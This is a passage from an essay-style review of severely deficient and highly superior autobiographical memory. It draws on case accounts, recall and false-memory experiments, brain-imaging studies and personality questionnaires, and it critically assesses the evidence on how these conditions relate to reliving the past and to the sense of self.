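McKinnon reasons about her past much as a stranger might. She assumes that the Cayman Islands were hot and that she and Green walked around a lot there, and she puts the trip "sometime between 2000 and 2010". She knows that she helped decorate for her high-school prom but did not go, and nothing else about it comes to mind. McKinnon had sung a solo in public three months before Hayasaki's visit. When she played the recording, she giggled in surprise at a tremble in her voice.

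Catherine Loveday, a neuroscientist at the University of Westminster, compares this kind of memory to what most of us know about our lives before the age of three. In *Could you have this memory disorder?* (Hammond, 2018), she points out that we can describe a few events from that time because we have heard about them or seen photographs, but we can't recall what they felt like. By this comparison, McKinnon knows about last year in much the same way that other people know about their second birthday.

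DR has developed a method of searching for a past event. She starts with a period of her life as an index, then moves from one personal fact to another until she reaches the event. Other people probably narrow down a search in a similar way, but DR says she never relives the event when she finds it. Sometimes she doesn't find it at all. She cannot freely recall particular events from a holiday, and hints from the people who were with her do not help.

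Hints help Giancotti, especially hints about places. His wife once mentioned a hamburger restaurant they used to visit, and he had no idea what she meant. When she told him which building it was in, he felt himself rush from the station to the entrance, up the escalators and into the restaurant, and then he knew that they had been there about six times in a year and that the avocado burgers were good. Sometimes he also recalls fragments of particular visits. This sounds closer to re-experiencing than anything McKinnon or DR describes. Giancotti may store more than he can usually recall, whereas DR's failure with hints suggests that she stores less in the first place, or stores it in a form that hints can't help her retrieve. His condition may also be milder than theirs.

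Without help, Giancotti mostly recalls things that happened repeatedly. After his grandfather died, he tried to write down everything he could remember about him. He wrote that his grandfather was kind, baked bread and pizza with the grandchildren in a stone oven, and kept bees, which he took Giancotti to see more than once. But Giancotti could not recall a single conversation or a scene with a beginning and an end. Dingfelder, by contrast, says she can tell many stories from her life, though it feels like repeating something she has read. She quickly forgets the weather, the clothes and the date, but remembers what matters to the plot.

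### Love, loss and resentment

McKinnon married Green in 1981, although her conservative father disapproved of her marrying a black man. She cannot recall a single moment of the marriage, but she plainly loves him. A marriage can apparently last more than thirty years without both partners being able to relive it, though it may help if one of them can. Green remembers meeting her when they worked at the same hospital, and he can describe her walking on stage to sing her solo.

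Green is also the one who remembers the couple's worst experiences. In 1986, when they lived in Arizona, a group of white men attacked him while he was fishing, and he came home with welts all over his head. He told Hayasaki that McKinnon went to get ice and began to cry. McKinnon knows that this happened and can imagine having been frightened, but recalling it does not bring the fear back.

McKinnon says much the same of grief and anger. According to Hammond, a death in the family feels as intense to her at the time as it would to anyone, but the feeling soon fades. She forgets arguments quickly, and jokes that this may be why she and Green are still together. She told Global News that it is "impossible for me to stay mad at somebody" because she doesn't remember. This fits the suggestion from Rebecca Sharrock's account of HSAM that reliving old emotions prolongs anger. But McKinnon may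 just have an easy temperament, and someone could stay angry because of a fact they know, such as that a brother once cheated them.

The veteran came to the clinic because of conflicts with other people, so poor memory for events does not guarantee getting along with others. Salim and colleagues do not say what the conflicts were about, and his memory may or may not have caused them.

Giancotti's experience of bereavement is more mixed than McKinnon's. He became disheartened while writing about his grandfather and gave up halfway through. Yet he says thinking about his grandfather still moves him, and that these are emotions he has now, "not replicas of past emotions". He believes he absorbed what mattered from their time together. He also says he understands why many people with SDAM bemoan it, particularly those who want to feel reunited with someone they have lost.

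McKinnon has said both that her condition is "not a loss", since she has never known anything else, and that she sometimes feels wistful when friends talk about their pasts. These statements are compatible, because she can see others enjoying something she can't without having lost it herself. DR gets frustrated in similar situations, for example when a friend is amazed that she has forgotten a trip they took together. Giancotti's wife is openly dismayed when he can't remember a place they both liked. A person with SDAM can get by on facts when alone, but friends and couples also use shared memories to enjoy each other's company, and these accounts mention the drawbacks of SDAM most often in that setting.

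### What they keep as records

McKinnon has SDAM but does not keep a diary, although Jill Price, who had far less need of one, did so for years. McKinnon once started a journal to see whether it would preserve her memories, but stopped after two or three days because she thought that trying to capture every moment would keep her from experiencing any. She borrowed a video camera for the start of a cruise and disliked it for the same reason. She takes no photographs, and there were none on her walls when Hayasaki visited. She sometimes refers to old emails.

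McKinnon had learned the anecdotes about her wedding from a photo album and could laugh in the right places, though she said that looking at the pictures was like watching somebody else's wedding. While she and her husband, Green, went through the album with Hayasaki, Green mentioned that a close friend had been there, which McKinnon had not known. The friend had taken the photographs, so she was in none of them. Hayasaki remarks that anyone might forget the person behind the camera. Most people, though, would have some other source to correct the album, while McKinnon had only her husband.

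Jarrett reports that Palombo and colleagues thought the three people in the 2015 cases had learned to make up for poor recall partly by studying diaries and photographs. This would help explain why they did better on recent events. If AA is McKinnon, diaries can't have helped her much, and retold stories are the more likely explanation. The two men may have relied more on written records.

Giancotti does rely on records. When he applied for his first job, a Japanese company asked him to describe a difficult problem he had faced at university and how he overcame it. He was sure there had been several but could not think of one. After some days, and advice from a friend, he put together an answer from his research notes. He can describe his attempt to write about his grandfather only because he saved the unfinished text and wrote down his thoughts about it soon afterwards. The veteran knows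 his past largely from what family and friends have told him.

### How they answer "who are you?"

McKinnon easily described herself to Levine in a few lines. Hayasaki found her bashful, curious and funny, with firm opinions, and a former Catholic who had decided religion was not for her. So she has a self-concept, and an ordinary one as far as anyone can tell. Part of it comes from what other people have told her, such as that she was a tomboy who read the encyclopedia for fun, but most people also get their ideas of themselves as small children from their parents. Nobody in these reports checked whether her view of her present character is accurate.

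These accounts differ most from what other people would say in how little continuity they describe with a past self. McKinnon said of her nephew's wedding, "Inside my head I don't have any proof that I was there." She has no impression of having been a child. When she looks at her 1972 yearbook photograph, she knows that the girl is her, but according to Hayasaki, once the picture is out of sight she feels she has always been the white-haired woman she is now. Giancotti can write a year-by-year history of his life, including schools, homes and turning points, but says it is "like being the world's top expert about a stranger's life".

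These remarks could mean that someone lacks the feeling of having done a particular thing, or that they lack the feeling of being the same person who did it. McKinnon's remark about the wedding is mostly of the first kind. Giancotti goes further when he writes that his past feels like someone else's, but he still treats it as his own. He regrets having lost his days with his grandfather and credits his university years with lessons he still uses. Neither of them seems to doubt being numerically the same person as the child in the photographs, which they know in the way they know other facts.

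They also have some of the material for a narrative identity. Giancotti can arrange his facts into stages of growth, and Dingfelder says the events she remembers fit together well because she has forgotten what is irrelevant. But Giancotti has no remembered scenes, and when asked whether he enjoyed his twenties, he can only answer "I think so".

The clinic discussed support with the veteran, including psychological treatment, but he declined it. He wanted to understand his condition and did not want to change how he lived.

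### Who comes forward, and what researchers have to rule out

All of these people describe their memory by contrast with other people's, which they have never experienced. McKinnon spent her youth believing that vivid stories about the past were inventions. Giancotti says he finds it very hard to tell which of his experiences are rare. A person with ordinary memory could make the opposite mistake, reading that others relive their pasts like films and concluding that their own faint recollections are a deficiency. Dingfelder tells readers who cannot mentally travel back to moments from their past that they probably have SDAM. This is too confident, because many people who volunteered for HSAM research misjudged their memories. After the 2015 paper, hundreds of people contacted Levine's team, and Levine told WIRED that testing might confirm only a dozen or so. By 2018 some five thousand people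 had taken the team's online survey, and many of them believed they had the condition, but Hammond notes that the respondents were self-selected.

The first cases were selected even more narrowly. McKinnon and Watkins both contacted the Toronto researchers after reading the same prediction by Tulving about intelligent, perfectly healthy people, so it is not surprising that both were intelligent and healthy. Someone with the same memory who was struggling at work, or had never read about psychology, would have been much less likely to recognise themselves or to write. The good jobs and contented lives in the early reports therefore show that SDAM is compatible with a good life, but not how common such lives are among people with SDAM. The veteran, who came through a clinic instead, was anxious when he arrived.

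Researchers also have to exclude other causes, because depression can make people's memories of their own lives vague and trauma can leave gaps. Two of the three people in the 2015 paper had experienced an episode of depression in adolescence. Palombo and colleagues found no sign that it had persisted. A single episode decades earlier seems unlikely to explain such a severe deficit, but with only three people studied, it can't be ruled out entirely. For DR, Conti and colleagues found no mood, anxiety or psychotic disorder. They also noted that she wasn't involved in a lawsuit or claiming disability benefits, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

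Dingfelder reassures readers that their memories are probably not repressed, and gives two reasons. The first is that nobody in the recorded cases has a history of trauma, but this is partly because researchers exclude people whose trauma might explain their poor memory. The second reason is better. People who lose memories through trauma tend to have conspicuous gaps in an otherwise normal past, whereas people with SDAM report that their memory has always been uniformly poor.

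It is difficult to verify that someone has never been able to relive their past. Somebody who cannot relive their childhood also cannot remember whether, at the age of eight, they could relive being six. McKinnon's quiz in 1977 is evidence that she had the problem by her early twenties, and a parent might recall whether a child ever talked about past events in detail. Without such evidence, "lifelong" means only that the person knows of no time when their memory was different.

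## Tests of recall and recordings of the brain

Researchers can check whether what a person recalls is true, measure how long the memory lasts, and record brain activity during recall, but they cannot observe what remembering is like for Jill Price or Susie McKinnon. Most of this work concerns HSAM, which involves an obvious skill to measure. Tests of SDAM are harder to interpret.

### Checking memories against documents

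In 2012, LePort and colleagues asked eleven people with HSAM to describe five events: their first day of elementary school, their eighteenth birthday, their first day at university, their last college exam, and moving into their first home away from their parents. The researchers chose these events because documents could confirm many of the details, and did not tell participants beforehand which events they would ask about. On average, people with HSAM gave 34 verifiable details and controls gave 11. Ten of the eleven made no errors, and the other got 32 of 33 details right. The researchers counted all the controls' details as correct without checking them, so the real gap may have been larger.

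When the researchers also counted details that nobody could check, such as conversations and feelings, the averages rose to 145 and 25. The evidence for near-perfect accuracy covers only about a quarter of what the people with HSAM recalled. Someone who gets an old address and the weather right deserves some trust about the rest, but a conversation is easier to misremember than an address. People also photograph and retell birthdays and first days at university, so accuracy might be lower for ordinary days.

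Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, cite the 2012 study for the claim that people with HSAM are right about 97% of the details that can be checked. But in the 2012 results, the group's average for checked personal details was above 99%. The group scored 97% for naming weekdays, as did the one person who made an error about the five events.

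The same people also took standard memory tests, with these average scores:

| Test | HSAM | Controls | Statistically reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning names for faces | 9.7 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Remembering objects in a picture | 6.0 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Retelling a short story | 17.4 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Repeating digits | 11.9 | 10.8 | No |
| Repeating digits backwards | 10.2 | 7.1 | No |
| Drawing a design from memory | 21.1 | 20.7 | No |
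| Learning word pairs | 3.4 | 3.0 | No |

The table suggests that researchers slightly overstate the case when they say, as they often do, that people with HSAM have ordinary memories for anything outside their own lives. But only seven people with HSAM retold the story, and with so many tests a difference or two could arise by chance. Several people also found repeating digits backwards so hard that they turned the digits into dates, which may have raised their scores. Later work has mostly found no advantage with material that an experimenter supplies. Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues (2025), in *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*, list working memory, verbal fluency, emotional memory and telling similar items apart among the abilities on which people with HSAM did no better than controls.

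### Forgetting over a week, a month and ten years

In 2016 LePort and colleagues measured how quickly people with HSAM forget. They telephoned 27 people with HSAM and 20 controls and asked them to describe each of the past seven days, beginning with waking up. They then asked about the same seven dates one year and ten years earlier. Participants had two minutes to describe each day. A month later the researchers called again without warning and asked about the original week.

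For the past week, the two groups gave about the same number of internal details. A month later, the people with HSAM gave roughly 18 more details per day than controls, based on the middle of the range the researchers report. The gap was about 17 details for days a year earlier and 14 for days ten years earlier, of which controls could recall almost nothing. At the one-month call, only half the controls could recall enough of the original week for the researchers to analyse the kinds of details they gave, although they had described those days aloud a few weeks before.

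Between the first call and the second, people with HSAM lost about 15 details per day, while controls lost about twice as many. The researchers separated gist, the details essential to a story, from peripheral details. If someone takes a brother to the dentist in the morning, the brother and the dentist are gist and the morning is peripheral. After a month, the memories of people with HSAM still contained a good proportion of peripheral details, while the controls who remembered anything had mostly kept the gist.

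LePort and colleagues concluded from this pattern that people with HSAM encode events normally but are better at consolidating them (making them last) and retrieving them. If they simply took in more at the time, they should also have had more to report about yesterday or last Thursday, but their advantage appeared only for older events.

The evidence for normal encoding is weaker than the evidence for slow forgetting. Almost everyone had more to say about the recent days than they could fit into two minutes, which may have hidden a difference between the groups. The researchers retested five people from each group with no time limit and again found no reliable difference, but with so few people they could have detected only a very large difference. Equal recall after a week also doesn't prove that both groups stored the events in the same way. Two people may know a phone number equally well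 today, but if only one noticed that it contains her birthday, she is more likely to remember it next year. Someone who automatically connects each event to its date could have a similar advantage.

The study also couldn't separate retention from retrieval. A control who recalls nothing about a day last month may have lost the memory or may be unable to retrieve it. Researchers could test this by showing people true and false details from their own recorded days. If controls could tell the true details from the false ones, more of their memories would have survived than their free recall suggests.

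Habitual rehearsal could explain why people with HSAM retain memories better. Some told researchers that they think about what they did on the same date one or five years earlier to help themselves fall asleep or pass the time in traffic, which could strengthen the memories even if they aren't trying to memorise them. Among 19 people with HSAM, those with more obsessive tendencies gave more consistent details a month later, and obsessiveness accounted for about 30% of the variation. However, Talbot and colleagues note in their review that a 2018 brain-scanning study found no relation between obsessive-compulsive traits and either the speed or the detail of recall in HSAM. Rehearsal remains plausible, but a correlation in 19 people cannot show that it produces the ability.

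### Three ways to produce a false memory

Patihis and colleagues gave 20 people with HSAM and 38 controls several tests that lead ordinary people to remember things that did not happen. In one, they studied twenty lists of fifteen related words. Each list left out an obvious associate. A list with bed, rest and dream, for example, might leave out sleep. When people later saw the missing words among others, those with HSAM wrongly recognised 70.3% of them and controls 70.8%. No one with HSAM accepted fewer than eight of the twenty. People with HSAM had learned the lists somewhat better, recognising 76.6% of the words that had really been on them, against 64.8% for controls.

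The researchers also tested whether misleading information could alter a memory. People watched two slideshows, one of a man stealing a woman's wallet while pretending to help her and one of a man breaking into a car. Later they read accounts of both, in which six of the hundred sentences contained false details. When they answered questions about the photographs, people with HSAM chose an average of 2.65 of the six false details, and controls chose 1.92. The difference was barely statistically significant.

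When the researchers asked where each detail had come from, the two groups were about equally likely to say they had seen a false one in the photographs. The extra errors in the HSAM group therefore seem to have come from people who chose a false detail without claiming to have seen it, and who may have done so because they remembered the misleading text well. These errors are not enough to conclude that HSAM makes people more suggestible.

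The test closest to ordinary life concerned United 93, the airliner that crashed in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. Researchers gave people a questionnaire that falsely stated that footage of the crash existed and asked whether they had seen it. Four of the 20 people with HSAM (20%) and 11 of the 38 controls (29%) said yes. In a later interview, after the researchers had explained exactly what footage they meant, the figures fell to 10% and 18%. These numbers are too small to show that the groups are equally susceptible. People with HSAM could be somewhat more resistant to this kind of error, but they are clearly not immune. Among them, better scores on the Public Events Quiz showed no sign of protecting against the error. Three of the ten higher scorers reported seeing the footage, compared with one of the ten lower scorers.

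People can also make errors by too readily accepting that something is familiar. In *Response bias, recollection, and familiarity in individuals with Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, Frithsen, Stark and Stark (2019) asked people whether they could recollect encountering an item earlier or merely knew that they had, and tested whether they remembered its source. People with HSAM were no better than controls at recollecting items or at distinguishing old ones from new. But they called more items old, whether or not they were.

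If that tendency extends to personal memories, it could slightly inflate scores for the unchecked personal events on the 10 Dates Quiz. But other studies do not show the tendency clearly. On the word lists used by Patihis and colleagues, people with HSAM wrongly accepted 19.7% of the unrelated words and controls accepted 25.2%. In the experiment by Santangelo and colleagues, people with HSAM wrongly accepted 26% of the new words and controls accepted 21%. Neither difference was reliable, and the two were in opposite directions.

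### How total is total recall?

BB, the British student with HSAM, gave detailed memories for 88.4% of 500 dates, according to Talbot and colleagues. This is extraordinary, but he gave none for more than fifty of the dates. Researchers later showed him, while he was in a scanner, fifty dates for which he had reported a memory three months earlier and fifty for which he had not. This time he reported a memory for 43 of the first fifty and 15 of the second. His recall of a particular day evidently varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, as other people's does.

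"Total recall" is therefore misleading about both completeness and accuracy. People with HSAM lack memories of some days and lose details of others. The memories that researchers can check against documents are very accurate, yet people with HSAM make ordinary errors when an experimenter gives them related words or misleading accounts. These findings are compatible if they reconstruct memories as everyone does, but from much more accurate material. Someone with HSAM would probably be a better witness than most people about which day a meeting took place, but would deserve no special trust about a detail they might have read in a newspaper afterwards.

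### Keeping memories out of mind

Only one study has directly tested the idea that unusually strong inhibition keeps people with HSAM from being flooded by memories. Talbot and colleagues gave six inhibition tasks to DT, a thirty-three-year-old Italian journalist with HSAM, and to twenty men of similar age and education. In one task, participants had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. In another, they had to complete sentences with a word that made no sense, such as saying that hens produce bananas. The researchers chose DT partly because he had no psychiatric diagnosis and reported good control over his memories.

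After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, DT did not do reliably better than the other men on any task. Their hypothesis implied that he would excel, so they concluded that inhibition was unlikely to be the best explanation for his memory. However, he scored above the controls' average on every accuracy measure, and on several tasks nearly everybody scored close to the maximum, which left little room to detect an advantage. In the most relevant task, which was harder, the men heard 24 items of clothing and then had to recall the rest from a form that already showed two-thirds of them. DT recalled 75% and the controls 49%, and the researchers estimated that about one man in eleven would do better than he did. A single person has to be very unusual to stand out from twenty controls, so the results are stronger evidence against extraordinary inhibition in DT than against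 good inhibition. They do show that HSAM doesn't require poor inhibition.

Talbot and colleagues suggest that having so many memories may itself keep a person from being flooded by them. The smell of rain might remind someone of a particular afternoon if only a few of their memories include it, but it may not bring back any one afternoon for someone who remembers hundreds of rainy ones. This idea, known as cue overload, would explain DT's peace of mind better than Price's distress.

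Santangelo and colleagues tested intentional forgetting more directly, in 12 people with HSAM and 30 controls. Participants saw a series of words, each followed a few seconds later by an instruction to remember or forget it. Five minutes after the series ended, they were asked to pick out all the words they had seen. The instruction to forget lowered recognition by 10 percentage points in people with HSAM and by 12 points in controls. The data were about four times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. People with HSAM can therefore forget unneeded words about as well as other people. However, forgetting a word seen seconds ago is much easier than forgetting a humiliating experience. The researchers also deliberately chose material for which people with HSAM have no advantage.

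### What people with SDAM can and cannot recall

Palombo and colleagues compared the three people in the original SDAM paper with matched groups of 9 to 21 healthy people. The three took standard tests of thinking and memory and the Autobiographical Interview, and rated how clearly they could picture each event. They recalled specific events poorly and had particular difficulty with visual information. Their learning and memory were otherwise normal on tasks that did not require recollecting a particular episode. Conti and colleagues add that all three had a deficit in visual memory, and that one also had trouble copying a complex figure while looking at it. Copying a visible figure does not require recollection, so at least one of the original cases had some difficulty beyond the definition of SDAM.

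DR, the Italian woman whom Conti and colleagues studied, did well on most tests of new learning. She recalled 11 words from a list after a delay and recognised 15, and she scored in the top band for remembering a short story. She could repeat seven digits forwards and five backwards. She was slightly impaired at adding numbers quickly and clearly impaired at identifying famous people. Her knowledge of public events was below the cut-off for two of the three periods tested and just above it for the third. People with HSAM, by contrast, do unusually well on public events, but researchers select them partly for that knowledge, and DR is only one person.

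On the Autobiographical Interview, DR's accounts contained a lower proportion of internal details than those of the seven comparison women. The difference was clearest for childhood, marginal for adolescence, and absent for early adulthood, later adulthood and the past year. The overall result was statistically significant only because the researchers tested solely for a deficit. A test for a difference in either direction would have missed the usual threshold, which is unsurprising with such a small comparison group.

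Conti and colleagues traced DR's lower proportion to the large number of general facts she gave, so it does not show that she recalled fewer details of the events themselves. The result supports her own description of her memories as abstract, but it is weaker evidence that she has lost specific details.

### A failure to remember or a failure to relive

DR says she cannot relive an event from any part of her life, but the interview detected a problem only for events before the age of eighteen. The three original cases showed a similar pattern. As a group, they did worse than controls on events from childhood and adolescence. Conti and colleagues suggest that DR developed ways of compensating in early adulthood, such as her method of searching through periods and facts. People also have more emails, conversations and knowledge of their routine to draw on for recent events, so they could give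 a normal number of details without reliving anything.

This fits the view that SDAM is a failure to relive past events. DR's normal learning of words and stories also fits, since a person can remember these without reliving the moment of learning them.

Other results suggest that some information is missing too. The three original cases were particularly poor at recalling how things looked, and DR could not recall holiday events even with hints from her companions, which is hard to explain by an absence of feeling alone. The missing information and the missing feeling may also go together. Most people would recall the colour of a restaurant's curtains by picturing the room, so anyone who cannot bring back the scene will have trouble reporting the colour.

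At present, the best conclusion is that people with SDAM fail to relive past events and often also lose some specific information about them, especially visual information. A staged event would help to show whether this loss of information is essential to SDAM. Researchers could record a museum visit taken by people with and without SDAM, then later ask them what they remembered and how much they relived the visit. If people with SDAM knew as much about the visit as controls did but reported no reliving, their problem could not be simple forgetting.

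The evidence from HSAM also separates recall from reliving. According to Talbot and colleagues, people with HSAM in the 2018 scanning study recalled personal events faster and in more detail than 21 controls did, but did not rate their reliving or their emotions as any stronger. Ratings are hard to compare across people, because someone who has always had vivid memories may give a middling rating to what others would call extreme. Still, if exceptional recall automatically brought exceptional reliving, the ratings would probably have been at least somewhat higher. This is a further reason to doubt that HSAM and SDAM are opposite ends of one dimension.

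### Brain activity and anatomy in HSAM

That study was the first to scan a group of people with HSAM during recall. It asked participants about the first or last time they had done something. It also tested general knowledge, such as lists of vegetables, on which people with HSAM were no faster than controls. Santangelo and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study, report that people with HSAM showed more activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and at the left junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. The difference was greatest while they were finding a memory and putting it together. These regions also communicated more strongly with areas that process sights and sounds and with other regions, including the hippocampus, which is essential for forming and recollecting memories of events.

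Like the recall tests, these results suggest unusually effective retrieval. They don't show that the extra brain activity produces it, because retrieving more details could itself require or cause more activity. Single-case studies have emphasised different regions: the lower middle prefrontal cortex in the elderly man GC, the precuneus (towards the back of the brain) in a second person, and the outer prefrontal cortex in a third. Talbot and colleagues reviewed twenty HSAM studies and concluded that people with HSAM use the normal network for autobiographical memory, but more intensely.

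The evidence for differences in anatomy is much weaker. In 2012 LePort and colleagues compared the brains of the eleven people with HSAM with those of nineteen controls and identified nine regions that differed. One was the uncinate fascicle, a bundle of fibres connecting the temporal and frontal lobes, which appeared more orderly in people with HSAM. However, all the controls were right-handed, while five of the eleven people with HSAM were left-handed or ambidextrous. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and head size but not for handedness, so handedness may explain some of the differences. Talbot and colleagues found no anatomical difference that reliably characterises HSAM across studies.

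In 2016 LePort and colleagues used one of the nine regions to compare HSAM with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They wrote that people with HSAM and people with the disorder both have an enlarged caudate and putamen, structures deep in the brain that are involved in habits. The main text of their 2012 paper describes a higher concentration of grey matter in this area on the right side, but the caption to the corresponding image describes a lower one. The proposed resemblance therefore cannot support any explanation of HSAM until a new and larger study confirms it.

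Findings about the hippocampus at rest have been more consistent. People with HSAM show weaker connections between the hippocampus and the networks that direct attention and pick out what is important, and stronger connections between the hippocampus and visual and auditory areas. Santangelo and colleagues infer that people with HSAM may process whatever they encounter more thoroughly, whether or not it matters. In the forgetting experiment, people with HSAM did show more activity in frontal and parietal areas when a word appeared, before they knew whether they would have to remember it.

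This proposal attributes some of the difference to encoding, while LePort and colleagues argued that encoding is normal. Both could be right if people with HSAM process events differently in a way that helps only later. But the extra activity in response to the words did not lead to better memory for them, so that activity alone is not evidence of better encoding. People with HSAM also showed more activity than controls in midline areas when they successfully forgot a word. The researchers think the HSAM participants had to work harder to forget because they had processed the words more thoroughly. But the participants may instead have approached the task differently without working harder. To test the proposal properly, researchers would have to scan people during everyday experiences and find out months later which ones they remembered.

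### Brain recordings in SDAM and aphantasia

Palombo and colleagues used two methods to test whether their three participants lacked the usual brain signs of recollection. They scanned the participants' brains during recall of personal events, and recorded electrical responses through scalp electrodes during a face recognition test. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen over seconds and shows roughly where activity occurs, while electrodes track changes within fractions of a second but locate them poorly. Neither method detected the signals that normally accompany recollection. During personal recall, activity was lower than usual in the prefrontal cortex and the precuneus.

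The face test is particularly useful because a person can recognise a face either by recollecting where they saw it or because it seems familiar. The three cases could do tasks that required only familiarity, but their recordings lacked the electrical sign of recollection. This supports their claim that they know things about the past without reliving it. A lack of interest in their own lives can't explain the result, because the faces were laboratory material. But three people is a very small sample, and an average signal too weak to detect doesn't prove that recollection never occurs.

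DR's scan gave a different result from theirs. Before the scan, she listed events from several periods of her life and people she had met in each. In the scanner, she saw these one at a time and decided whether each came before or after the previous one. She was as accurate as nineteen younger women at ordering people and perhaps slightly less accurate at ordering events. When she ordered events, as opposed to people, her primary visual cortex was more active than theirs. Conti and colleagues suggest that she was working harder to compensate. This is possible, but the task doesn't show what happens in her brain when she tries to relive something, because she could have put a graduation after a holiday by knowing the years, without recollecting either.

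People with aphantasia show a partly similar pattern. Their hippocampal activity differed less between recalling personal events and doing arithmetic than that of controls did. Their visual areas were more active than those of controls during recall, but lacked the normal coordination with the right hippocampus. They also gave fewer internal details about their lives and were less confident in their memories. The more important difference may be in how visual areas work with the hippocampus, since activity in visual areas evidently does not mean that a person is seeing a picture in their head.

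Peng and Levine (2025), in *Cortical thickness and volume differences in individuals with Severely-Deficient Autobiographical Memory*, describe recent work that combined brain scans with deep learning to study a larger group with SDAM. It also found reduced communication between the early visual cortex, which receives information from the eyes, and the rear of the hippocampus. This would make sense if people with SDAM remember what happened mainly as facts and have trouble recalling how it looked. But many of them report little or no mental imagery, known as aphantasia, and the finding might reflect that more than their poor autobiographical memory. Comparing people who have only one of the two conditions would help separate the two explanations. Conti and colleagues noted in 2023 that no study had formally tested mental imagery in people with SDAM, so it isn't clear whether DR has aphantasia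 as well.

Anatomical findings in SDAM are as unsettled as those in HSAM. DR's cortex was thinner than that of five comparison women in four areas, including the retrosplenial complex, which is involved in recollection, and part of the angular gyrus. Each difference was only moderately reliable, and Conti and colleagues mention no correction for the number of areas compared. Peng and Levine found that overall thickness and volume in their SDAM group were comparable to those of healthy controls. Most of the few differences they saw were in the opposite direction, with areas associated with general knowledge seeming slightly thicker and larger in SDAM. The right hippocampus is usually larger than the left, but in people with SDAM the two were equal or the left was larger.

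Peng and Levine suggest that SDAM may involve a greater reliance on words and facts from early in development. Scans of adults can't show whether this reliance or the brain differences came first, since decades of remembering life as facts might also affect the brain. Peng and Levine presented these results on a conference poster and described the differences as subtle, so for now the safest conclusion is that people with SDAM have broadly normal brain anatomy.

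### Reliving, brain signals and the self

Brain recordings are most useful here as a check on self-report. If a person who reports no reliving also lacks the brain signals that accompany recollection in others, they are less likely to have misjudged an ordinary memory. This check matters because researchers can't use SDAM to test whether felt continuity requires reliving unless some people with SDAM truly do not relive the past.

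Researchers would still have to ask people how continuous they feel with their past, because the recordings do not show this. Someone might recollect nothing from childhood and still feel sure of having been that child, or relive a childhood birthday and feel that it happened to a stranger. The same recollection signal could accompany either feeling. Researchers would also need separate tests for self-concept and narrative identity.

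The middle of the prefrontal cortex, which was unusually active during recall in HSAM, also takes part in thinking about oneself, but the extra activity does not show that people with HSAM have a stronger self. In the experiment by Santangelo and colleagues, the lower part of this region was also especially active when people with HSAM forgot single words on instruction. Those words had no evident connection with who they were, so extra activity in the region can accompany tasks that have little to do with the self.

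## Questionnaires on personality and the uses of memory

Recall tests and brain scans show little about how people see themselves or what they use their memories for, so researchers also use questionnaires. They have mostly asked people with HSAM about their temperament and people with aphantasia about how they remember, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare. Hardly any of the questions ask directly about selfhood.

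### Obsessive symptoms in HSAM

In 2016 LePort and colleagues gave 32 people with HSAM the Leyton Obsessional Inventory, which has 69 questions about obsessive and compulsive symptoms. Their scores averaged 31.75. In the norms that J. Cooper published in 1970, 17 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder averaged 33.3 and 101 healthy people averaged 10.05. Partly because of these figures, LePort and colleagues suggested that HSAM might be an unusual form of the disorder.

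The resemblance is less impressive given the scores of the laboratory's own controls. Eighteen of them took the inventory and averaged 23.22, more than double the 1970 figure. People with HSAM still scored reliably higher, but by about 9 points, compared with 22 points above the 1970 figure. LePort and colleagues used an online survey, whereas Cooper had interviewed people in person, and people may admit more to a website than to a psychiatrist. If so, patients with the disorder would probably also score above 33 online, and the match with HSAM would disappear, but the team did not test any patients.

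Scores within the HSAM group also varied a lot. If they followed a bell curve, about one person in five with HSAM would be less obsessive than the average control. This fits the cases of GC and the twenty-year-old student, two well-studied people with HSAM who had no obsessive symptoms. LePort and colleagues mention that many patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder have poor memories of their own lives, perhaps because they are often also depressed. Obsessiveness may help some people keep their memories, but it isn't enough to produce HSAM.

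### Absorption, fantasy and worry

The psychologist Lawrence Patihis gave a much wider set of questionnaires to the 20 people with HSAM and 38 controls who took part in the false-memory experiments. *Individual Differences and Correlates of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* considers imaginative absorption, strong emotion and good sleep as possible explanations for the ability. Absorption is a tendency to become fully caught up in an experience, such as music or a sunset. Fantasy proneness is a tendency towards long, lifelike daydreams.

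| Average score | HSAM | Controls | Reliable difference, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 90.4 | 72.6 | Yes |
| Fantasy proneness (out of 25) | 11.3 | 8.1 | Yes |
| Anxiety: worry and low confidence | 2.52 | 2.17 | Yes |
| Anxiety: bodily tension | 2.20 | 2.04 | No |
| Emotional detachment | 2.00 | 2.34 | Yes |
| Tolerance for ambiguity | 4.15 | 4.76 | Yes |
| Sharing other people's feelings | 39.2 | 37.3 | No |
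| Hours of sleep in a week | 49.9 | 50.7 | No |

Patihis compared the groups on about twenty scales and did not correct for the number of comparisons, because with so few people a correction would have hidden even quite large differences. This is reasonable in exploratory work, but only the difference in absorption would survive a correction for twenty tests. The findings on worry, detachment and ambiguity need to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on them.

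Some of the questions also come close to asking whether a person has HSAM. The absorption item with the largest difference between the groups was about recollecting past experiences so clearly that it is like living them again. When Patihis left out the two items on each scale that mention memory, absorption and fantasy proneness were still related to scores on the 10 Dates Quiz. But the remaining absorption items included one about sometimes feeling and experiencing things "as I did when I was a child", which had the third-largest difference between the groups.

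This item is probably the closest to felt continuity, and people with HSAM agreed with it much more than controls did. But Rebecca Sharrock's account shows that agreeing with it doesn't mean a person identifies with the child they used to be.

### Temperament as cause or effect

Patihis suggests that temperament could strengthen memory. An imaginative person might look forward to an event, pay close attention during it, and go over it afterwards, each of which could make it easier to remember. Within the HSAM group, people with higher scores for absorption and fantasy proneness did better on the 10 Dates Quiz, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.58. Patihis points out that differences between the people who volunteer as HSAM participants and those who volunteer as controls would not explain these correlations.

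The same correlations could also appear if the memory came first. Someone who can recall thousands of days in detail has more to daydream about. Unwanted memories might make them worry, and being used to knowing exactly what happened might make them impatient with ambiguity. But a person who dislikes uncertainty might equally take more trouble to keep dates straight. Patihis acknowledges that the influence could run either way or both ways, or that something else could cause both the temperament and the memory.

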